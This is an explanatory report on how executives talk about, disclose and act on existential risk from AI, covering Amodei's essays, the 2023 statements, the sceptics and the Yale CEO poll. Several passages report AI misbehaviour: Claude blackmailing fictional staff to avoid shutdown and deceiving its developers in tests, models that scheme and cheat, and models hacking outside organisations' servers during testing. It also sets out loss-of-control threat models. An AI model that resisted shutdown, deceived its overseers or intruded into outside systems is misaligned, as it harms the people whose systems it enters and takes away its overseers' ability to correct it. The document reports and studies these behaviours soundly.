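# Existential risk from AI in the boardroom: what business leaders say, disclose and do about it

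## What existential risk from AI means for a business leader

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists discussed it for decades before it reached company boards. It is now a business matter because private companies build the most capable AI systems, and the leaders of those companies have called the danger real. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Executives at banks, retailers, chipmakers and insurers buy, supply, finance or insure the same technology. They also have to decide whether the possibility of a catastrophe should change how they run their companies.

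### Extinction, catastrophe and the end of a company

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks according to their scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Only a risk that is both global and terminal counts as existential. Bostrom classed even a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

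The word "existential" describes the size of the possible loss, however likely or unlikely it is. For Bostrom, a risk exists whenever people cannot rule out the outcome on the best knowledge they have. His example is the first atomic bomb test, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but it was still a risk for the people deciding at the time because they could not rule it out. A chief executive who thinks an AI disaster very unlikely can therefore still agree that the risk is existential.

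A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as a million deaths, that humanity would survive. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, draw a similar line between events that set back civilisation worldwide and events that end in extinction. The US Code, as published by GovInfo, confines "existential risk" to human extinction, which leaves out a future in which people survive under permanent subjugation. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic risk", which begins where a model could help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer can therefore meet its legal duty to file a plan for "catastrophic risk" in California without addressing extinction.

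Existential risk differs from ordinary business risk in who bears the loss and whether managers can learn from past failures. Suppose a retailer launches an AI shopping assistant that keeps recommending goods it does not stock. Sales fall, some customers leave, and the retailer withdraws the product and does better next time. Most of the loss falls on the company and its owners, and past failures give managers some idea of its size. Managers have no such record for an existential risk. Bostrom argued that people learned to manage hazards by trial and error, which cannot work for extinction because nobody gets a second try. The loss would also fall almost entirely on people outside the company, making it an extreme externality, a cost of a decision that others bear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts,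 notes that many AI-related harms are already externalities and that legal liability for them remains unclear.

Business writing adds a third meaning. In a strategy memo, an "existential threat" usually threatens the survival of one company or industry. *The Wrong Apocalypse* (Pignataro, 2026) gives an example. Between 28 January and 13 February 2026, makers of enterprise software lost more than $2 trillion in market value after Anthropic released tools that could draft legal documents and manage accounts. Investors questioned why anyone would keep paying for the older products. The threat may well be fatal to some of those firms, but humanity could replace anything it lost. Threats to a company and threats to humanity also tend to push managers in opposite directions, since a leader who fears for the company has a reason to adopt AI faster and one who fears for humanity has a reason to want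 it slower. A survey answer or earnings call that uses the word "existential" without explanation is close to useless unless the reader can find out which meaning was intended.

Some warnings fit none of these categories. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan, told the 2026 World Economic Forum that a rapid roll-out of AI would cause "civil unrest" unless governments and companies softened its effect on jobs, Computer Weekly reported. That is a grave social risk but not an existential one. Executives also discuss different levels of risk within a single text. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared present AI models to cars and aircraft, which can kill many people if badly made. He added that later systems might be more like weaponizable nuclear material, and so threaten humanity rather than "just" public safety.

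### Two routes to catastrophe

Most of the scenarios that executives discuss involve people using AI to do deliberate harm or AI escaping human control. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) uses the same two categories. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) adds the seizure of power by a state or company, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change.

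Among deliberate misuses of AI, people worry most about biological weapons. Amodei argues that few people have both the motive and the ability to kill on a mass scale, because someone able to make a plague is probably a trained virologist with a career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers lacks the skill. An AI system that guided anyone through the work step by step would supply that skill. In a passage quoted by The Irish Times (2026), he wrote that such weapons could, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth, which would make the risk existential as well as catastrophic. The evidence that AI gives this kind of help is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which one OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and a trial in which AI without safeguards substantially helped with harmless stand-ins for weapons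 work. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, though they used small samples and older models, and an attacker would still have to obtain materials and carry out difficult procedures. Cyberattacks are the other main worry. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster and larger. By June Amodei was arguing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown a potential to disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. Damage on that scale would be catastrophic, but it is harder to see how it would cause human extinction.

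Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires systems that are able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The usual worry is that the tendency would come from misalignment, meaning that training has left a system with goals its makers did not intend. Experts disagree sharply, with some finding extinction by this route plausible and others expecting that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Amodei rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but thinks training is unpredictable enough to make misalignment a real risk. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI lacked the capacity for sustained independent operation, but they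 wrote this before two disclosures by AI companies. ABC11 reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and that days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked three outside organisations during testing. An intrusion is much less serious than a system that nobody can shut down, and observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails.

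Misuse and loss of control require different safeguards. Checks on customers and filters on dangerous questions help prevent misuse, because the danger comes from the user. They do little to prevent loss of control, which can begin at the developer before any customer has the product. One of the models in the July incidents was still in internal testing. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then does the same, would make both problems worse. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that this process could give attackers far stronger weapons and fatally weaken human oversight.

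### Who controls what

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have the widest choices. Brookings counts roughly five to eight such companies under SB 53, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Their leaders decide what to train and how quickly, which tests a model must pass, who may use it and when it goes on sale. Of the three conditions for loss of control, they largely determine two, ability and tendency. But no developer controls its rivals, which is one reason to doubt, as Walther (2026) does in *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, that the public can rely on a handful of firms to prevent the worst.

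Suppliers of chips and computing power can decide whom to serve, how much to supply and on what terms, and a large supplier that restricted supply would slow several developers at once. They have much less control over what customers train on the hardware. Investors can refuse to fund a company, vote against its directors or make safety a condition of the next funding round. Insurers can raise premiums, demand safeguards or exclude AI from policies, but their influence weakens as the potential loss grows, because a policy has no value if nobody survives to claim on it.

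Deployers are companies that use AI in their own work or products without building the underlying model, and they are by far the largest group. Companies increasingly see AI as essential, but without human input its actions could lead to bad or even disastrous outcomes (EconoFact, 2026). A bank cannot retrain the model it rents, but it can choose its supplier. It can also limit the system's access to files, code and the internet or require human approval before certain actions, as listed in Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). These choices give deployers a good deal of control over the remaining condition, opportunity. One retailer's caution makes almost no difference to existential risk, but caution by the operators of power grids and payment systems matters more.

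These groups overlap. Google builds frontier models, designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power and holds a stake in Anthropic, so its executives may face several of these choices at once.

### What counts as a change of strategy

A company has changed its strategy if it commits money, time or authority differently than it would have without the concern. It might delay a model's release, or develop more capable models more slowly than it could so that safety work can keep up, which is known as pacing. It might move money from new products to safety research. It might change its corporate structure, for example by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A company that deploys AI can drop a supplier it considers reckless. A developer can also disclose more, for instance by publishing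 a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

A lobbying position, such as Anthropic's, also counts. Through 2025 the company backed laws that required developers to be open about their safety procedures. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the largest models and for the government to have the power to block their deployment, and he wrote that Anthropic intended to put "substantial financial backing" behind its legislative proposals. These measures would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. A speech, a set of principles or an advisory committee without authority does not meet the standard, because the company can carry on as before.

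Establishing motive is the hard part. A company may delay a release because it is short of chips, or switch suppliers because the new one is cheaper. The motive is clearer when records from the time give the reason, or when no ordinary commercial motive would explain the choice.

### From cheap statements to costly action

Economists use the term cheap talk for a message that binds nobody and that the sender can send without penalty, whether or not it is true. Much of what executives say in public about extinction is close to this, and it shows only what they are willing to be heard saying. Quartz wrote that the argument in Amodei's January essay might be sincere but that the timing was "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated its chatbot on the same day and a warning about a powerful technology also advertises it. A warning that invites regulation of the speaker's own product is further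 from cheap talk, since it puts the speaker's business at some risk. Reassurance from a company with something to sell deserves the same suspicion as a warning that doubles as advertising.

Surveys give business leaders less reason to answer for publicity, at least when the answers are anonymous, and show how common an opinion is among those who replied. But they do not bind anyone either. A company risks more by getting a formal document wrong. Before it can sell shares to the US public for the first time, it must file an S-1 with the securities regulator. The S-1 includes risk factors, which are statements of what could harm the company or its investors, and the company can face legal claims if it misleads investors. But lawyers also list remote dangers to protect against lawsuits. A risk factor about catastrophe is therefore good evidence that the company thought the danger worth disclosing,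 but weak evidence that its managers expect it or have a plan.

Insurers' and investors' decisions are more informative than their commentary because they risk their own money on them. But they price the losses they would bear themselves, so a falling share price or a new insurance exclusion is much more likely to reflect lawsuits or lost customers than the risk of human extinction.

A company's conduct is the strongest evidence of what its leaders believe, provided that it involves some sacrifice. Amodei wrote that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to bear "quite significant costs", but the evidence would be the company actually bearing them. His example is the safety documents published with each model, often hundreds of pages long, which he says take effort that the company could have spent on commercial advantage. Such sacrifices show that a company was willing to make them, but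 they don't show that anyone became safer, because a sincere company can spend a great deal on a measure that does not work.

Experiments and economic theory help identify causes. An experiment that randomly varies the information people receive can show whether, for example, talk of extinction draws their attention away from present harms, though the subjects are rarely chief executives. Theory can predict what a company with given incentives would do. It is most useful for explaining inaction, because a leader who fears a catastrophe may still change nothing if a rival would take the company's place.

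## What executives have said in public

Public statements are weak evidence, but they are dated, so anyone can check whether an executive began warning about AI before or after he had any to sell. Most of the speakers were vague about how likely a catastrophe is. How much their proposals would have cost them also matters when judging their statements.

### The early warnings and the 2023 letters

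Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was among the first prominent executives to warn about the danger. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and suggested national or international oversight. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to regulate it. That June he told an audience, perhaps jokingly, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By the end of the year, he and Musk had responded to the danger by helping to found OpenAI to develop the technology they feared.

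Altman's tone changed as OpenAI grew. In November 2023, a year after the company released ChatGPT, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction, and the only specific drawback he named was upheaval in the labour market. Someone who followed only Altman could reasonably have concluded by then that success had ended his worry about extinction.

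The first large public appeal came in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if they refused. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) recalls the letter's warnings of "profound risks to society and humanity" and of an "out-of-control" corporate rush. The letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and gave no probabilities for any of them. Unlike most later statements, it set a threshold and a time limit. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, no leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within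 months.

Two months later those three chief executives did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. It gives no probability or date, and proposes no remedy beyond making the risk "a global priority". The Center wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously, and people could sign such a short statement without agreeing on what should follow.

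The business signatories came overwhelmingly from technology. They included Bill Gates, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI. At the largest listed companies, the signatories were a level or two below the top. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer, but neither company's chief executive did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

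### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is far more specific than either letter about timing, but only for the arrival of "powerful AI". Amodei defined this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He saw a "decent chance" of such AI arriving within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within a few. He gave no such figures for catastrophe. He called misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability but did not state it, and he thought humanity's odds of coming through were good if it acted carefully.

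Anthropic's researchers find that AI models absorb a jumble of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and Amodei worries that some of these motives could lead to a loss of human control. A model might pick up a taste for rebellion from science fiction, or take a moral idea to the extreme of killing people. He expects some fraction of these quirks to be both persistent and destructive, and to become more dangerous as models grow more capable. Amodei rejects the pessimists' argument that a system trained on enough varied tasks will learn to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and will eventually seize it from people. He objects that this treats a loose argument about incentives as a proof and assumes, for instance, that a model pursues one goal single-mindedly.

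Amodei had some evidence for this. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's model, Claude, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down, and it deceived its developers after being trained on data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Critics call such tests entrapment. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that one of the worrying results came from Anthropic's real training environments. That is a fair answer to the objection that the tests are artificial. But a model that misbehaves in a test is still far from one that overpowers humanity, and no experiment he describes measures how far.

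His remedies were modest compared with the danger. He wanted developers to train models to have a good character, learn to inspect their internal workings, monitor them in use and publish what went wrong. He asked governments mainly for laws requiring transparency and, as Quartz noted, controls on chip exports. He argued that stricter measures should wait for stronger evidence, because regulation burdens people who doubt the risk, and they could be right.

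By June Amodei thought that evidence had arrived, at least for some of the dangers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and modelled his proposals for regulating AI on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He proposed mandatory outside tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would look for dangers in cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. A government could block or reverse a release only on those four grounds, with protections against political favouritism. He now thought powerful AI was likely if progress kept to its trend for another year or two. He gave no dates for the dangers, but wrote that biological risks "may soon" follow the cyber risks and that serious loss-of-control risks "may not be far behind". On what should happen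 if AI came to threaten humanity as a whole, he said only that it might require more aggressive rules.

In five months, Amodei had moved from asking for disclosure to asking for a state veto over his own products. On job losses, however, his essays partly support press reports from spring 2026 that he and Altman were softening their tone as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. In January he predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In June he gave no figure, denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and stressed that Anthropic helps customers do more with the staff they have. He still saw a "decent possibility" of large and lasting job losses, and he discussed a universal basic income in case they came.

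Altman is an even weaker example of softening before a share sale, because he had already written in 2024 that he had no fear of people running out of things to do. Both men became more outspoken about extinction and loss of control as the sales approached.

### The appeals to world leaders

In June 2026, Altman told the leaders of the G7 countries that OpenAI would be subject to US law but recognised the sovereignty of the democracies in the room, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Within days, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging developers to slow down together. According to Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026),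 Altman also argued for pacing AI development in an interview with Fortune and accepted that AI could escape human control.

Altman and Amodei both spoke to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI", as quoted in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Both also warned of AI in the wrong hands, and of one company or country holding too much of its power. Neither gave odds or a date for these risks in the remarks that news agencies quoted. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, went further than either executive, telling the same meeting that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

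The executives' requests were practical but mild. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to adopt common testing standards. Altman asked for international standards, quick reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them. Both said their companies would slow down if they saw a threat, and Altman added that OpenAI had done so on its own in the past. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that each company had released new models in the short time since the two men first called for pacing. These releases were consistent with the promise, which applied only to recognised threats, but the promise leaves each company a lot of discretion because it decides what counts as a threat from its own models.

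Officials were divided over the executives' appeal for international rules. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right", and he planned to make the control of AI central to the UK's leadership of the G20. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any "new global governance structure". China's ambassador called for countries to be free to choose their own AI and warned against "digital hegemony". President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States, where both companies are based, rejected global regulation, so the appeal was a fairly safe one to make.

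### The executives who disagree

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has been the most prominent opponent. In a CBS interview that month he said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, and he called the predictions irresponsible. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, sets out the rest of his case. Huang accepts that safety matters but sees it as an engineering problem. He thinks AI companies should have engineers work on safety and verification instead of frightening people, and legislators should hold the companies to existing law before writing new laws. He wants to develop AI "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Elsewhere he called the predictions "hurtful", according to Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, and a "distraction" that is "not grounded on science", according to Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen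 Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*.

Huang's estimate of zero applies only to extinction by 2030. It contradicts people such as Coxon who fear extinction by the end of the decade, but not Amodei, who says that AI could become dangerously capable within a few years and that the danger can be overcome. Huang also gave no technical reason why people could not lose control of a much more capable system. His demand for science is reasonable, since the warnings rest largely on extrapolation and laboratory tests, but a probability of exactly zero needs scientific support too.

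Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm funds AI start-ups, argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error", because software is not alive and has no wants. Amodei in effect replies in his January essay. He says nobody fears that a robot vacuum cleaner will turn murderous, yet developers have already watched AI models deceive, cheat and scheme, though the developers did not intend this. The two disagree about whether a system must want something in the way an animal does before it can pursue a harmful aim. The test results suggest that it need not, although they don't measure the scale of harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, publishing as thezvi, is much harsher about Andreessen in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He accuses him of bad faith and blames economic interests for the wider backlash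 against talk of risk.

Other heads of large technology companies have tended to dismiss the danger in milder terms or avoid the subject. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". By April 2024 he was making a narrower claim, that nothing the field would build in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human abilities. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has said that AI tools are much more likely to save people than to destroy them. The position of Sundar Pichai of Google is less clear. Asked about the downsides in April 2023, he said that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, but the broadcast then turned to disinformation and fake images. Eric Schmidt, a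 former chief executive of Google, used the phrase "existential risk" in May 2023, but explained it as a great many people "harmed or killed", which would be catastrophic but not necessarily existential.

Leaders outside technology have seldom discussed extinction. The investor Warren Buffett came close at his company's 2024 annual meeting, where he compared AI to nuclear weapons and described it as a genie partly out of its bottle, but the harm he went on to describe was fraud. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, whose warning of civil unrest concerned jobs, had compared AI with the printing press and the steam engine in his 2024 letter to shareholders. Neither man was denying a risk to humanity. They spoke as people who own and run businesses that will use AI, and fraud and redundancies are the harms those businesses would face first.

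### Belief, salesmanship and self-interest

Executives may give the warnings because they believe them, because they want to advertise a powerful product, or because they want rules that protect established companies. Each of these competing explanations has implications that can be checked.

If executives' fear of AI is sincere, it should predate their businesses, and people with nothing to sell should share it. Both are largely true. Musk and Altman warned about AI before OpenAI existed. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Coxon's resignation is also evidence of sincerity, since he gave his warning as he was leaving the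 company.

Alexander concludes that the cynical explanations are "clearly false", but this evidence supports only the narrower claim that executives did not invent the danger to sell AI. They may still have learned to make use of it, and Altman's decade of shifting emphasis is difficult to explain by belief alone. Executives could also be sincere and wrong. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders mean what they say but sees no reason to believe them. He argues that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist movement, an online intellectual community with a long-standing interest in AI catastrophe. If he is right, their agreement is weaker evidence of the danger than it appears. That objection applies less to the researchers in the survey, who were chosen because they had presented papers at large AI conferences.

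Serazio and Kahn both explain the warnings as a sales pitch, though neither accuses anyone of lying. Serazio argues that the warnings make AI look powerful. Investors who have put enormous sums into it need to believe that it can do extraordinary things, and a technology able to end civilisation should also be able to handle routine office work. Kahn argues that the warnings help Anthropic win customers' trust. Its safety work has also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which large companies will pay for, so an essay about AI's dangers also gives them a reason to buy from Anthropic.

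Some of what executives have said fits Serazio's version. In early September, while Altman was issuing warnings, he was also telling important customers that a forthcoming model would be the first to invent things "in a way that matters", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). The timing proves little, however, because these companies release products so often that almost any warning will come close to a release. A stronger objection is that most of the people selling AI don't issue such warnings. Nvidia has gained more than almost any company from the belief that AI is powerful, yet Huang wants the predictions to stop. Amodei reports that many in the industry think AI needs "better marketing", by which they mean less alarm. If warnings of doom were known to sell AI, Amazon and Microsoft would presumably be issuing them too.

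That objection doesn't apply to Kahn's version, because only a company with a reputation for safety can profit from advertising one. His version also fits the warnings' wording. At the Security Council, Amodei followed his remark about a risk to humanity by saying that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing such risks. In his January essay he returned repeatedly to the written "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour, which Kahn points out helps distinguish Claude from its competitors. Axios reports that Altman wants people to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company".

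The third explanation is regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Andreessen made the argument in 2023 by borrowing an old story about the prohibition of alcohol. Baptists supported the ban out of conviction and bootleggers supported it because it raised the price of their whiskey, and he cast AI chief executives as the bootleggers, hoping for a government-approved cartel that would shut out start-ups and free, open models. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, reaches a similar worry from the opposite political direction, seeing the more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how society governs it. (Some critics add that such warnings distract from harms AI already causes, as Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues.)

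Amodei's proposals would mostly bind large developers and spare small ones, the opposite of what a company seeking regulatory capture should favour. He writes that Anthropic helped to craft the state transparency laws it supported and worked to exempt smaller companies from them. His June plan would apply only above a threshold of computing power that few start-ups could afford to reach. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on the largest developers, though companies hoping to use regulation to limit competition would have had good reason to welcome it. Amodei had "mixed feelings" about the bill.

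Two parts of the capture argument are stronger. A developer that helps draft a law will tend to draft one it can already comply with, and Anthropic was publishing long safety documents before any state required them. Amodei also wants democracies to deny advanced chips to adversaries, chiefly China. He cites security, but the policy would also hold back Anthropic's main foreign competitors. Huang has the opposite interest, since Nvidia sells the chips.

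Huang's version of the charge is that the companies giving the warnings are really asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". He did not say which laws. Amodei asks for new duties in his June essay and does not seek exemption from existing ones. Competition law may be the closest fit, because rival companies that agreed to slow down together might need protection from it.

These explanations can all be true of the same person, because they concern different things: what he believes, how his words affect sales, and who gains from the rules he wants. Suppose someone who fears AI starts a company devoted to making it safe. The safety work makes the product dependable, so businesses buy it. The company then asks for a law requiring tests that it already runs, and compliance costs its rivals more. The founder need not be dishonest at any point. Competition also affects who gets heard, since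 a founder whose caution brought in no customers would probably not be addressing the Security Council. Huang, a sceptic, may likewise be entirely sincere, even though his company would sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down.

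## What surveys of executives show

Most chief executives have never discussed human extinction from AI in public, so the speeches of a few AI leaders show little about what the rest think. Surveys reach more of them, but only one published poll, run by Yale University in June 2023, appears to have asked chief executives whether AI could destroy humanity. The larger surveys of 2026 covered hackers, recessions and returns on investment, and gave chief executives who feared extinction almost no way to say so.

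### The Yale poll of June 2023

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor who runs Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute, polled chief executives at an online summit about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Egan reported the results exclusively for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. The 119 respondents included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom, and of drug, media and manufacturing companies.

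Of the chief executives surveyed, 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8% said in five. The other 58% said this could never happen and they were "not worried". About 50 chief executives therefore thought extinction possible within a decade, and 69 ruled it out. Sonnenfeld called the findings "pretty dark and alarming".

On a separate question, 42% said the potential catastrophe from AI was overstated and 58% said it was not. The percentages match those of the extinction question, but here the majority took the danger seriously. If the same 119 people answered both questions, at least 19 of them said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the catastrophe was not overstated. They may have taken "catastrophe" to mean something short of extinction, such as mass unemployment, or they may have answered in a hurry. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg,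 Little Consensus On AI Future*, a magazine report from the same event, reports the reverse, with 42% saying AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% saying it could not. CNN's version is probably right, because Yale gave it the results directly, but the conflict between the two reports makes this question weak evidence of what the executives believed.

The chief executives agreed far more about the benefits. Only 13% thought the opportunity from AI was overstated. At least 29% must therefore have believed that AI could destroy humanity within ten years without thinking the opportunity overstated. Discussion at the summit was mostly about the opportunity. One chief executive after another described how their company was already using AI, and Walmart's Doug McMillon said it often felt as though "we're only limited by our imaginations". Yale did not publish individual answers, so McMillon's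 answer on extinction is not public.

### Why 42% is not a forecast

People who agree that something "could" happen may disagree enormously about how likely it is. If everyone in the 42% put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and everyone else put it at zero, the group's average would be about 0.04%. If everyone in the 42% instead put the chance at one in two, the average would be 21%, but the poll result would be the same. The Yale poll came close to measuring whether chief executives thought there was a risk in Bostrom's sense, meaning one they could not rule out, but it did not measure how large they thought the risk was.

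The answer options also kept some executives from reporting their views accurately. According to CNN, the options were five years, ten years and never, so a chief executive who feared a disaster in 2050 had no accurate answer. The "never" option also combined the belief that extinction could not happen with a lack of worry about it. Many people might think extinction is barely possible and not worry about it, but they could report only one of those views.

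The 119 were also not a sample of chief executives in general. The summit was invitation-only, according to the Fortune article *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). More than 250 leaders attended, some of them from government, universities and entertainment. The chief executives who answered had accepted Yale's invitation to an event mainly about AI, so they may have been more anxious or more excited about it than their peers. A result of 42% in a random sample of 119 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, but that margin accounts only for chance, not for how the guests were selected.

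Some news reports stated the result more strongly than the survey did. CNN's headline kept the word "could". Taylor's headline said the chief executives "fear" the outcome, and the magazine Chief Executive wrote that they "expected it might" happen. Al-Sibai's *42 Percent of CEOs Think AI May Destroy Humanity This Decade* moved up the deadline by saying "this decade", since ten years from June 2023 runs to 2033. The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) mistook the percentage for a number of people, attributed the belief to a "vast majority", and said that a large number of chief executives believe AI "will destroy humanity".

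In a poll at a Yale event, 50 of the 119 chief executives who answered said AI could destroy humanity within ten years. A headline saying that 42% of chief executives think AI will end humanity is wrong, because the respondents said only that AI could do so and the poll covered only chief executives at the event.

### No poll since 2023

Yale still holds its summits, but its published results now cover other subjects. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024) describes the June 2024 summit and reports no vote on extinction. Its examples include Chipotle's robot for making tortilla chips and the modelling that helped the grocer Kroger halve its checkout times. At the June 2025 summit, which more than 150 chief executives attended, Yale asked whether excitement about AI had led to overinvestment. According to *Dizzying deal delirium* (Sonnenfeld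 and Henriques, 2025), 60% of those polled said it had not, while the other 40% were worried and thought a correction was imminent. That September, Yale surveyed 70 executives in Washington about White House policies, from tariffs to health care (Axios, *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds*, 2025).

No other organisation seems to have published a poll of executives about extinction, or about a catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths, since the one in 2023. Without a later poll, nobody can say whether chief executives have become more or less worried, or whether the July 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, or the warnings to the Security Council that September, changed any minds in other industries. The gap probably exists because survey sponsors don't consider extinction a business question. Most of them sell advice or membership to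 the kind of company they survey, and an answer about extinction would give them little to offer a client.

### What the 2026 surveys measured

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, has the most obvious commercial interest. In its survey, cybersecurity was chief executives' top worry, and the firm is working with partners to build AI models for cyber defence. Its US chief executive, Tim Walsh, called the weaknesses in companies' ageing computer systems a "multi-billion dollar business opportunity" in an interview for *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

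The Conference Board is a non-profit research group that sells companies membership and event sponsorship, so it has less at stake in any particular answer. It published an annual survey in *CEOs Start 2026 on Edge, Citing Uncertainty as Top Threat* (2026). It also runs a quarterly confidence survey with the Business Council, a forum for the heads of very large companies. Peck (2026) reported the October results in *CEO confidence drops into negative territory*.

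*The CEO Agenda 2026* (Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) presents joint findings from the Oliver Wyman Forum and the New York Stock Exchange as a case for bold moves on AI and acquisitions. The Oliver Wyman Forum belongs to a management consultancy, and consultants are paid for this kind of work. The exchange earns fees from listed companies. BCG, another consultancy that advises on AI, supplied the figures in the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026).

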